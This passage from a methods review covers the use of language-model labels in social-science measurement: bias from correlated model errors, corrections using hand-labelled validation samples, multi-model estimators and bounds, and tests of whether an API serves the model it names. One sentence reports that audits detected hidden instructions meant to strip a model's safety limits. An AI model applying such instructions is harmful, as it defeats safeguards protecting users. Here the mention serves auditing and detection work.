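These ranges may exaggerate how much the estimates from a simpler study would vary. The regression also included the model's rating of the news's magnitude and the interaction of that rating with the label, so the label's coefficient describes a positive headline with a magnitude of zero. This may be why most of the one-day estimates for good news are negative.

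The results for bills were more stable. Four models labelled 10,000 bills with various prompts, and Ludwig and colleagues related five topics to three covariates: the sponsor's party, the sponsor's ideological score and whether the bill began in the Senate. The table shows four of the 15 relations, in percentage points:

| Topic and covariate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
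| Health, Democratic sponsor | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Health, Senate bill | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Government operations, Democratic sponsor | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Public lands and water, Senate bill | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Of the 15 ranges, only the one for government operations and party clearly includes both positive and negative values, and two others reach zero after rounding. So most combinations gave the same direction for a relation but different sizes. The estimates for health and party differ by a factor of five.

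A few changed labels can produce that difference. If each party sponsored half of 10,000 bills, changing 65 labels could move the gap from 0.3 to 1.6 points. Two prompts can therefore produce the same label for more than 99% of bills and still lead to quite different conclusions about the parties.

This may explain why Asirvatham and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI during the project, are much more optimistic. They compared GPT's labels with human ones on more than 1,000 annotation tasks and found the two generally indistinguishable. Prompts with the same meaning also gave very similar results. This is broader evidence than two datasets can provide. But labels that resemble a typical human rater's are not enough for studying a one-point gap, because a typical rater's mistakes can also be related to party.

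Asirvatham and colleagues test for one source of such mistakes, which they call shortcut inference. A model might rate a speech as favourable to environmental protection because the rest of it sounds like a Democrat's. Its errors would then almost inevitably be related to party. The test is to remove everything about the environment from the speech and have the model rate it again. If the rating stays high, the model must have inferred it from something else.

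Camuffo and colleagues found much larger effects in texts about business strategy, where small changes in wording, context or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend combining labels from several prompts, models and repeated calls. This makes the result less dependent on any one choice and leaves less room to search for a combination that gives a significant result, a danger Dell and Rambachan also point out. But averaging doesn't correct errors that every combination makes, such as wrongly adding the same Democratic bills.

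### Agreement among models

Suppose three models each classify 90% of bills correctly as health or not. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of the bills and wrong on 0.1%, so a unanimous label is wrong about once in 730 cases. Now suppose that all three models misclassify the same 5% of bills because of misleading wording, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each model is still 90% accurate, but a unanimous label is now wrong 5.8% of the time, about forty times as often.

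Real models' mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random.

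Random picking is a low baseline for how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But a researcher who counts the models' votes gets the same result whatever the reason for their shared mistakes.

Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A researcher who takes the best model from each of three developers will therefore probably get labels that are less independent than the different brand names suggest. Replacing the reference measurement with a strong model's answers isn't safe either. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

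*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of a common flaw, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so their errors would be correlated even without one.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that agreement by itself can't even establish how many health bills there are. Let $\theta$ now be the share of health bills, and let $u$ be a pattern of answers from several models, such as "yes, yes, no". Write $q_1(u)$ for the probability of that pattern on health bills and $q_0(u)$ for its probability on other bills. The researcher observes only how common each pattern is overall:

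$$p(u)=\theta\,q_1(u)+(1-\theta)\,q_0(u).$$

If the answers are unrelated to the truth, then $q_1(u)=q_0(u)=p(u)$, and the equation holds for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1, even if the models agree on every bill. Assuming that health bills get at least as many "yes" answers as other bills doesn't help, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption.

Nobody doubts that the leading models' answers are related to what a bill is about, but this confidence comes from experience with bills whose topics people already know. The size of the estimate also depends on how strong the relation is. Chen and colleagues therefore add outside information about the models' accuracy.

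A 1979 method by Dawid and Skene avoids this by assuming that raters err independently once the true label is given. It can then estimate each rater's error rates from the raters' answers alone. Dell and Rambachan see little reason to expect language models to err independently, because they have similar architectures and overlapping training texts, and some were trained on the outputs of others.

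*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the models' errors are independent, requiring independence only among texts with similar features, such as length, language and writing style. This would allow for all the models tending to mislabel long bills, because length is one of the features, but not for a shared misunderstanding that the recorded features don't capture.

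### Defining the concept as the output

One can also avoid the problem by defining the category as whatever the model labels that way. If "health bill" means any bill that GPT-4o labels "health" in response to a particular prompt, then $V_r=\hat V_r$, every error is zero and the plug-in estimate is correct. This is the right definition for some studies. For example, someone studying how a platform's automatic filter treats political posts is interested in the filter's outputs, whether or not an expert would agree with them.

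But most researchers who label bills want to learn about Congress. Ludwig and colleagues ask what these researchers would have learned if 60% of the combinations of model and prompt showed a positive relation and 40% a negative one, and whether economists would have to redo all their studies based on the old model each time a new one came out. Dell and Rambachan add that two researchers who used different models, or even different prompts, would be studying different concepts under the same name, so their results would not be comparable.

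Social scientists often define concepts by a procedure, and a model's labels could be defended on the same grounds. One well-known measure of economic policy uncertainty counts newspaper articles that contain certain words, and other rules would give a different series. A saved copy of an open-weight model with a fixed prompt and greedy decoding is about as repeatable as a word count, but its rule is much harder to criticize. Critics can read the list of words and argue that one doesn't belong there, but they can't read the model's rule for "health" from its parameters.

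Camuffo and colleagues advise against using a model's labels when experts disagree about a concept in a meaningful way and not just because of noise, even though the labels are most tempting when experts disagree. Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing the model's labels with the experts' and studying where they differ. They also want researchers to distinguish a concept that nobody could measure to the researchers' satisfaction from one that researchers could measure but would rather not pay for.

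Such a comparison would help with the bill on gun-injury research, which a model files under health and the experts file under crime. It would show that the written rubric needs a rule for bills that fit two topics. Once the researcher has chosen a rule, there is again a reference measurement for judging whether the model's label is correct.

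## What does a small hand-labelled sample repair, and what if there is none?

A researcher can usually get the reference measurement for a few hundred bills, even when getting it for every bill is impractical. If those bills are a random subset of the study's bills, the researcher can use them to measure how the model's mistakes relate to party, then subtract the resulting bias from the study's estimate. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals and no assumption about why it makes mistakes.

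### Estimating the error and subtracting it

The model in the earlier example finds every health bill but also mislabels 3% of the Democratic bills as "health". The true shares of health bills are 12% for Democrats and 8% for Republicans. The researcher now has 5,000 bills, half from each party, and draws 125 at random from each as a validation sample.

1. Regress the model's labels on party for the other 4,750 bills. The model labels 15% of the Democratic bills and 8% of the Republican bills "health", so the plug-in estimate is seven percentage points.
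2. Have trained annotators label the 250 validation bills, and calculate the model's error on each, $\Delta_r=\hat V_r-V_r$. The error is 1 for a bill the model wrongly added, −1 for a health bill it missed and 0 for the rest.
3. Regress the errors on party. They average 3% for Democratic bills and zero for Republican ones, so the coefficient is three points.
4. Subtract it from the plug-in estimate, which leaves $7-3=4$ points.

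In symbols, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\beta^{\text{debiased}}=\hat\beta-\hat\lambda_{\Delta|W}.$$

The formula printed in *Large Language Models* has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which must be a misprint. In the paper's Proposition 3, the plug-in estimate equals the true coefficient plus $\lambda_{\Delta|W}$, so the correction must subtract $\lambda_{\Delta|W}$. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan also tell readers to run the two regressions and subtract. Adding the three points would give a gap of ten.

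A single validation sample won't give exactly three points. The 125 Democratic bills contain 3.75 wrongly added ones on average. If the sample contains four, the researcher subtracts 3.2 points and reports a gap of 3.8. If it contains two, the researcher subtracts 1.6 points and reports 5.4. The standard error has to allow for this as well as for the ordinary sampling noise in the model's labels:

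$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.85+0.08\times0.92}{2375}+\frac{0.03\times0.97}{125}}=\sqrt{0.000085+0.000233}\approx0.018.$$

That is 1.8 percentage points. A researcher who ignored the model and compared the parties using only the 250 hand labels would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88+0.08\times0.92}{125}}\approx0.038,$$

or 3.8 points. The model helps because its errors vary much less from bill to bill than the topics do. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and adds the chance that the true gap of four points turns out significant at the 5% level.

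| Bills labelled by hand | Standard error, hand labels alone | Standard error, corrected | Chance of significance, hand labels alone | Chance of significance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 12% | 40% |
| 250 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 18% | 61% |
| 500 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 32% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 56% | 89% |

The validation sample has to be large enough to contain several of the model's mistakes. With 125 Democratic bills in the sample, the chance of drawing none of the wrongly added ones is about 2%, but it would be 28% if the model had wrongly added only 1% of the Democratic bills. If the sample contained none, the researcher would subtract nothing and report too small a standard error.

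### The same correction as a missing-data problem

Dell and Rambachan describe the task as one of missing data. The reference measurement is missing for most of the bills, and the researcher fills the gaps with the model's labels. Their estimator of the share of health bills among $N$ bills is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat V_i+\frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\,(V_i-\hat V_i)\Big].$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if annotators labelled bill $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the researcher selected it for labelling. If every bill has the same probability, this is the average of the model's labels plus the average of $V_i-\hat V_i$ on the hand-labelled bills. The second average is added because the difference is $V_i-\hat V_i$ rather than $\hat V_i-V_i$.

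Prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method from machine learning, uses the same expression for an average. Design-based supervised learning, which political scientists introduced in the same year, applies the correction to the moment condition of a regression. It first trains a predictor on the hand labels, and this predictor can combine the labels of several models with other information about each text. Bad predictions widen the confidence interval, but all these methods remain valid because they rely on the selection probabilities, which the researcher controls.

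The selection probabilities don't have to be equal, which is useful for rare topics. In the example, the model labels 575 of the 5,000 bills "health". The researcher could draw half of the validation sample from those 575 bills and half from the other 4,425. Since all the mistakes are among the 575, this would reduce the standard error of the party gap from 1.8 points to about 1 point. But each hand-labelled bill from the larger group would then represent about 35 bills, so finding even one health bill there that the model had missed would change the estimate a lot.

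Labelling only bills that contain certain keywords, or only those the model called "health", doesn't work, because all other bills then have a selection probability of zero and the researcher never sees the health bills among them that the model missed. Dell and Rambachan warn against this common shortcut and suggest giving texts that are harder to classify, or closer in meaning to the topic, a higher but known probability of selection.

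Mistakes in the hand labels carry over into the corrected result. If the annotators wrongly called 1% of the Democratic bills "health", the corrected gap would average five points instead of four. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend spending the money on a small sample of very good labels. For a yes-or-no label and a reasonably accurate model, they find that a couple of hundred labels are often enough.

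### How much the model adds

How many hand labels the model is worth depends on how closely its labels follow the reference measurement. Dell and Rambachan give a formula by Broska, Howes and Van Loon for the case of an average. With $n$ hand-labelled texts out of $N$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the two kinds of label, the effective number of hand labels is

$$n_0=\frac{nN}{n+(N-n)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

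In the example, the correlation is about 0.925, so 250 hand labels and 5,000 model labels together estimate the overall share of health bills as precisely as 1,330 hand labels would. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 330 hand labels. Collecting more model labels wouldn't help much at that correlation, because $n_0$ can't exceed $n/(1-\rho^2)$ however large $N$ is.

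A model can be highly accurate and still have a low correlation with the reference measurement. Suppose that 10% of bills concern health, and that a model misses half of them and wrongly adds the same number of other bills. It labels 90% of the bills correctly, but the correlation is only 0.44. Subtracting the model's average error would then be worse than ignoring the model, because the result would be only as precise as one from about 225 hand labels, and the researcher has 250.

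One can avoid this loss by giving the model less weight. Write $\bar V_n$ for the average hand label, and $\bar{\hat V}_n$ and $\bar{\hat V}_N$ for the averages of the model's labels over the validation sample and over all the bills. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat\theta_c=\bar V_n+c\,\big(\bar{\hat V}_N-\bar{\hat V}_n\big).$$

With $c=1$ this is the full correction, and with $c=0$ it uses only the hand labels. The best weight in this example is 0.44, which makes the estimate with 250 hand labels about as precise as one from 310 hand labels alone. The formula for $n_0$ gives the precision at the best weight, and the researcher can estimate that weight from the validation sample.

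### Results on congressional bills

Ludwig and colleagues also tested the correction in their simulations on congressional bills. In each sample of 5,000 bills, they used the experts' labels for 250 to correct the plug-in estimate. They then compared the corrected estimate with the coefficient from the experts' labels for all 10,000 bills.

The plug-in estimates were often badly biased, but the corrected ones had almost no bias for any combination of topic, covariate, model and prompt. About 95% of the corrected confidence intervals contained the right coefficient, as they should. In every case, the corrected estimates also had a lower mean squared error than estimates from the validation sample alone. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the right coefficient, so it includes both bias and noise. Results were similar with only 125 hand-labelled bills.

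Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using the validation sample to choose the model and prompt with the smallest estimated bias. But if a researcher compares dozens of prompts on the same 250 bills, the winner's estimated bias will be small partly by luck, so a correction based on those bills will tend to be too small. Dell and Rambachan require a predictor that is fixed in advance or trained on separate data. A researcher can meet this requirement by using some of the hand labels to choose the prompt and the rest to estimate the correction.

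### A less favourable result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about combining hand labels with model labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets of material such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example, that the British Conservatives' manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. For each hypothesis they ran one regression with the human labels and one with a model's labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if the difference was significant in only one regression, or significant in both but in opposite directions.

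GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two kinds of case, weighting them equally, to get an overall rate of 31%. Other leading models in the study did about as well, but the error rate for the smallest was around 50%, barely below the 53% for random labels.

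Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, half of the conclusions drawn from some labels were wrong, even though those labels had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed and wrongly added cases) of 93%.

Two corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, reduced the false positives. Confidence-driven inference selects texts on which the model is likely to be wrong and learns how much weight to give the model's labels. With as few as 100 human labels, it reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%. But the corrections missed true differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best, though it still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

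### Why the two studies differ

Both studies find that corrections remove most of the false certainty in model labels. They disagree about whether the model's labels are worth adding to the human ones, partly because of how the results are scored.

In the example with 5,000 bills, the plug-in estimate of seven points is almost always significant and has the right sign, so Baumann and colleagues would count it as correct. The corrected estimate averages four points, which is the true difference, but it is significant only 61% of the time, so they would count it as wrong in the other 39%. Yet the corrected estimate has the lower mean squared error. Baumann and colleagues report the accuracy of estimated sizes separately, and it is poor for uncorrected labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was within 10% of the true one in only 2.7% of cases.

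This scoring also explains the 20% error rate for human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues treat those labels as free of mistakes, so the wrong conclusions come from using 1,000 texts instead of the whole dataset. The whole dataset is also only a sample, yet the scoring counts a difference with a p-value of 0.06 in it as no difference. Error rates for hypotheses close to the 0.05 threshold were near 70%.

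Scoring explains why a corrected estimate can look worse than an uncorrected one, but not why it would do worse than the human labels alone. Part of the reason is probably that some studies have less unlabelled text for each human label. Ludwig and colleagues hand-labelled 5% of their bills, so a perfect model could have given them the equivalent of 20 times as many labels. In the comparison with 1,000 human labels, annotators had labelled between 10% and 70% of each dataset. If they have already labelled 1,000 of 1,600 texts, even a perfect model can add labels for only the other 600.

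The labels were also poor on some of the 37 tasks, with average F1 scores as low as 0.2, and the formula for $n_0$ shows that such labels add almost nothing. An average over all the tasks therefore hides those where the model helps. A study with hundreds of thousands of bills and an accurate model is in a much better position than the average study in Baumann and colleagues' collection. The researcher can check whether this is so by estimating $\rho$ from the validation sample.

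Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher could deliberately choose among the models and prompts they tested to get a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and to reverse 68% of the real differences. Ludwig and colleagues point out that estimates corrected with a validation sample are all estimates of the same quantity, so there is less to gain from searching. A dishonest researcher could still pick the most favourable of many noisy estimates, so it helps to commit to a model and prompt in advance.

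### Labels from another collection

Sometimes the only hand labels available are for different texts. A researcher might have the experts' labels for bills from Congress but want to know what share of state bills concern health. Dell and Rambachan describe two assumptions that would let the researcher use the congressional labels for the state bills.

In the example, the model finds every health bill in Congress and wrongly adds about 1.7% of the others. Suppose it labels 20% of the state bills "health". *Measurement stability* means that the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both collections. The share of health bills, $\theta$, then satisfies

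$$0.20=\theta+0.017\,(1-\theta),$$

so it is about 18.6%. *Outcome stability* means that a bill labelled "health" is equally likely to be a health bill in both collections. In Congress that probability is 87%, so the estimate for the states is $0.87\times0.20$, or 17.4%.

For topic labels, measurement stability is usually the better assumption. If health bills are more common in the states, a larger share of the model's "health" labels will be correct, so outcome stability fails. But state bills may also be worded differently, which could change the model's error rates, and the labels from Congress aren't enough to check whether it does.

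### Several models instead of hand labels

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Naoki Egami and Sooahn Shin use three or more models and no hand labels. If three models each label a bill yes or no, there are eight possible patterns, such as "yes, yes, no". The shares of the patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are independent. The seven unknowns are the share of health bills and, for each model, the rate at which it correctly labels health bills and the rate at which it mislabels other bills as health bills. The researcher can solve for all seven if the models' errors are independent given the true label and each model is at least somewhat informative.

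The next step turns each model's label into a number that is right on average. If model $j$ finds a share $\eta_1$ of the health bills and wrongly adds a share $\eta_0$ of the others, this number is

$$M_j=\frac{\hat V_j-\eta_0}{\eta_1-\eta_0}.$$

With $\eta_1=0.9$ and $\eta_0=0.05$, a "yes" counts as about 1.12 and a "no" as about −0.06. These values average 1 over many health bills and 0 over many other bills, so the researcher can use them in a regression in place of the true labels.

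The rates are only estimates, so Egami and Shin combine three models in a way that reduces the effect of small errors in them:

$$H=M_1M_2+M_1M_3+M_2M_3-2M_1M_2M_3.$$

Suppose errors in the rates make every $M_j$ average $1+e$ on health bills instead of 1. The terms in $e$ then cancel in the average of $H$, which is $3(1+e)^2-2(1+e)^3 = 1-3e^2-2e^3$.

The method's correctness depends on the independence assumption, even though Egami and Shin require it only among texts with similar features and similar values of the other variables in the regression. If all three models wrongly label the same 3% of Democratic bills "health", and the recorded features don't distinguish those bills, the method treats the models' agreement as evidence that the labels are right, and the estimated gap stays at seven points.

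With three models, the data can't show whether the independence assumption holds, because seven unknowns can always be fitted to seven numbers. Four models provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six restrictions to test, but passing that test doesn't prove independence. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different developers, varied prompts and, where possible, independent human labels, even imperfect ones.

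They also tried the method on real data where the assumption might fail. Using 1,412 online complaints in China, they tested whether accusing prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing affected the chance that the complaint reached higher authorities. The regression coefficient from the expert labels was −1.04. Labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4, used one at a time, gave estimates between −1.87 and −0.39. Combining the three gave −0.84, and design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.28.

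When Egami and Shin resampled the complaints 500 times, the 95% intervals from the three-model method contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning and between 15% and 57% for the single models. Combining models therefore brought coverage much closer to 95% in this study, but the intervals were still too narrow. A researcher with even a few hand labels can use them to correct the three-model estimate, which makes it valid whether or not the models err independently.

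### Bounds that allow any shared mistakes

Chen and colleagues, who proved that agreement among models can't by itself establish how common health bills are, give up the independence assumption. They assume instead that a model's accuracy is above some minimum. Suppose it finds at least a share $a$ of the texts in a category and correctly rejects at least a share $b$ of the others. If it labels a share $w$ of all texts positive, the true share $\theta$ must satisfy

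$$\frac{w+b-1}{b}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{w}{a}.$$

The upper limit holds because the model labels at least $a\theta$ of the texts positive. The lower limit holds because the model wrongly labels at most $(1-b)(1-\theta)$ of the texts positive.

Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts judged toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of them toxic. Given its measured accuracy of 79.5% on toxic responses and 87.1% on the others, the true share must lie between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in the two accuracy figures widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 didn't narrow it. Storing only the number of "toxic" labels for each response would make the range almost twice as wide, because the counts don't show which model gave each label.

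The ranges can be too wide to detect small differences. In the study of bills, suppose the researcher knows only that the model is at least 95% accurate on health bills and on other bills, for both parties. Then health bills make up between 10.5% and 15.8% of Democrats' bills and between 3.2% and 8.4% of Republicans' bills. The gap is between 2.1 and 12.6 points, so the researcher can still conclude that the Democratic share is larger.

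Chen and colleagues took the minimum accuracies from expert labels on the same responses. A researcher without labels would have to borrow the figures from another study and assume that they still hold. The minimums also have to hold for each party's bills separately, because a model that is 95% accurate overall could be much less accurate on one party's bills, and the limits on the gap would then be wrong.

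### When there may be no single right label

All the methods so far assume that each text has a correct label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question this. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them independently, using the same written instructions they gave to 13 models. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the researchers. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models.

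Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements between human and model labels come from ambiguous texts or rules, so a researcher shouldn't assume the human label is right whenever the two differ. They propose using disagreement among models to find texts for people to review. For the ambiguity that remains, they construct ambiguity-aware bounds, which give a range of results without requiring a true label for every text.

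If 4% of each party's bills could reasonably be labelled as either health or non-health, the party gap could be up to four percentage points larger or smaller than the gap among the clear cases. When gaps are as small as those in this example, such ambiguity can matter as much as the model's mistakes.

The main assumption behind the bounds is that disagreement among models indicates ambiguity. Models that share a mistake agree on the wrong label, which would make the range too narrow. A weak model that disagrees with the rest on clear texts would make it too wide. Similar rates of agreement also don't show that a model's remaining errors are unrelated to party.

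Dell and Rambachan would still use hand labels in this situation because annotators can apply an explicit rule that others can inspect and criticise, not because people are more reliable than models. Bounds are more useful for texts that remain ambiguous after the researcher has made the rules as clear as possible.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents must also choose whether to correct its answers or trust them. Ludwig and colleagues argue that simulated answers can supplement a small sample of human answers but not fully replace it. How to combine the two depends on whether the study is about many questions or many people.

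The Choices13K dataset contains more than a million choices between lotteries, made by nearly 15,000 people. A researcher who wanted the average answer over thousands of such problems could ask people about a random tenth of them and have a model simulate answers to all of them. The researcher could then use the average difference between human and simulated answers on that tenth to correct the model's average for the rest. For a single new survey question, there is no collection of questions to sample from, so the researcher has to sample people instead.

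Suppose a researcher knows the age, education and region of 10,000 people, interviews a random 500 of them and has a model predict all 10,000 answers. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual answers, the formula for $n_0$ gives the 500 interviews an effective sample size of about 547. With a correlation of 0.6, it is about 760. A model can reproduce the population's average opinion but still be poor at predicting who holds which opinion, and then it adds little to the interviews.

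The alternatives to human data are less convincing for survey answers than for bill topics. Different models were probably trained on many of the same published polls, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Ambiguity-aware bounds don't address the main problem, because how people would answer a given question is a matter of fact, not interpretation. A researcher with no human answers can only assume that the model's accuracy on past surveys carries over to the new one, although leakage may have inflated that accuracy.

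## Is the model behind the interface the one that was named, and does it stay the same?

A hand-labelled sample can correct only the labels of the model it was used to check. Suppose a researcher finds in March that a model wrongly labels 3% of Democratic bills "health", then uses the same service in April to label a new collection. If the company has changed the model in between and it now wrongly labels 6%, the researcher will subtract three points from the party gap instead of six. Benchmark scores and training cutoffs also describe only one version of a model.

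A researcher can avoid part of the problem by saving all the labels first and then drawing the validation sample at random from the labelled bills. The sample measures the errors in the saved labels, whichever model produced them, so the measurement is still valid if the model changed halfway through. But anyone who applies an old error rate to new texts, or relies on a model's release date to rule out leakage, needs to know which model produced the output.

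### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A different response doesn't prove that the model has changed, because most services sample their tokens at random. The arithmetic on a server can vary too. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. On a machine that kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers inside the network. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), cited in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), traced differences between runs on one processor to changing batch sizes, and proposed software whose results don't depend on the batch. Commercial services also spread requests over many processors, which adds variation.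 When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around a stable average.

Such differences are tiny, but they can change which token comes next when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the response may then diverge. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding, and none of the responses exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. One-word topic labels should be more stable, because only one token has to match and, for most bills, the top two labels aren't nearly tied.

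Companies also change their systems on purpose. They may adjust the weights, a hidden system prompt, a safety classifier or the routing of requests. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that no public notice links to a named version and date. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only five document a name that users can pin to one fixed version. Only two publicly list the version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has offered the general name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

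Even when a provider pins a model name to one version, outsiders can't check that it serves that version. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that publishes enough information for a user to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety reports. A fixed version can also malfunction. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone found them and, at the peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

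Finally, a company may knowingly serve a model that is cheaper to run than the one it names. It might use a smaller model or a quantized copy, which saves memory by storing each weight in, say, 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This is mainly a concern with companies that host other developers' models.

### Comparing the interface with a trusted copy

Because of random sampling, a researcher has to compare distributions of responses. Let $P$ be the distribution from a trusted copy and $Q$ the one from the interface. Statisticians call a test of whether $P=Q$, based on samples from both, a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models as follows:

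1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten responses per prompt from each source at temperature 1, or 250 from each in total.
3. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Average these similarities within each source and between the two sources, and calculate the distance $\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\bar k_{PQ}$.
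5. Shuffle the responses between the two sources many times and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

For example, suppose a trusted copy labels an ambiguous bill "health" 60% of the time and "welfare" 40% of the time, while the interface gives 80% and 20%. Two responses from the copy agree with probability $0.36+0.16=0.52$, two from the interface with probability $0.64+0.04=0.68$, and one from each with probability $0.48+0.08=0.56$. The distance is $0.52+0.68-2\times0.56=0.08$. Identical distributions have a distance of zero, but small samples from identical models also produce some distance by chance, so step 5 is needed.

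In simulations with copies of five open-weight models altered by quantization or watermarking, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but when both models came from the Llama family, it detected the change only about three quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (particular models offered by particular companies) in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. All the endpoints served Llama models, so Meta's published weights were the trusted copy. Eleven differed from that copy, even though the test accepted both full and 16-bit precision. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

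A formatting difference can cause a test to flag a service even when the model is no worse. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of test flagged one service every time. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

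### One call per prompt

Zhu and colleagues wanted a test that a dishonest company would find hard to notice. Ten identical requests in a row look suspicious, so their method sends each prompt only once and does the repetition on the trusted copy:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations and send each to the interface once.
2. Generate 100 responses to each prompt with the trusted copy.
3. Score every response by how surprising its tokens are to the trusted copy. For each token, find its rank in the copy's list of possible next tokens, from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
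4. For each prompt, calculate the share of the copy's responses that score lower than the interface's response, and break ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the interface serves the same model, its response is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the interface serves a model that chooses less probable tokens, too many of the shares will be close to 1.

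Zhu and colleagues average the detection rate over every proportion of altered responses, from none to all, so their figures are lower than the rate for a complete substitution. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64. For 8-bit copies they were between 0.05 and 0.13, and a test that ignored the data would score 0.05. Hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safety limits were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

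The method needs the trusted copy's full ranking of tokens, so it works only for open-weight models. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts both tests with checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. With the same seed, a genuine copy should choose almost exactly the same tokens, so each token provides evidence. But the company has to use a seed that the researcher knows.

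### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Many resellers offer access to closed models such as Claude and GPT, and a researcher can check a reseller's endpoint by using the developer's official one as the trusted copy. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change each time. Questions between these extremes can distinguish models, because one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others answer differently.

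Fang and colleagues first have the official model generate such facts and keep those it answers consistently. They then ask it the questions again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers to 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. To be cautious, they use an upper confidence limit on this rate, which here is about 4.4%. A reseller's endpoint fails if it gives more mismatches than that rate would plausibly produce, which means 16 or more mismatches if it answers all 224 questions.

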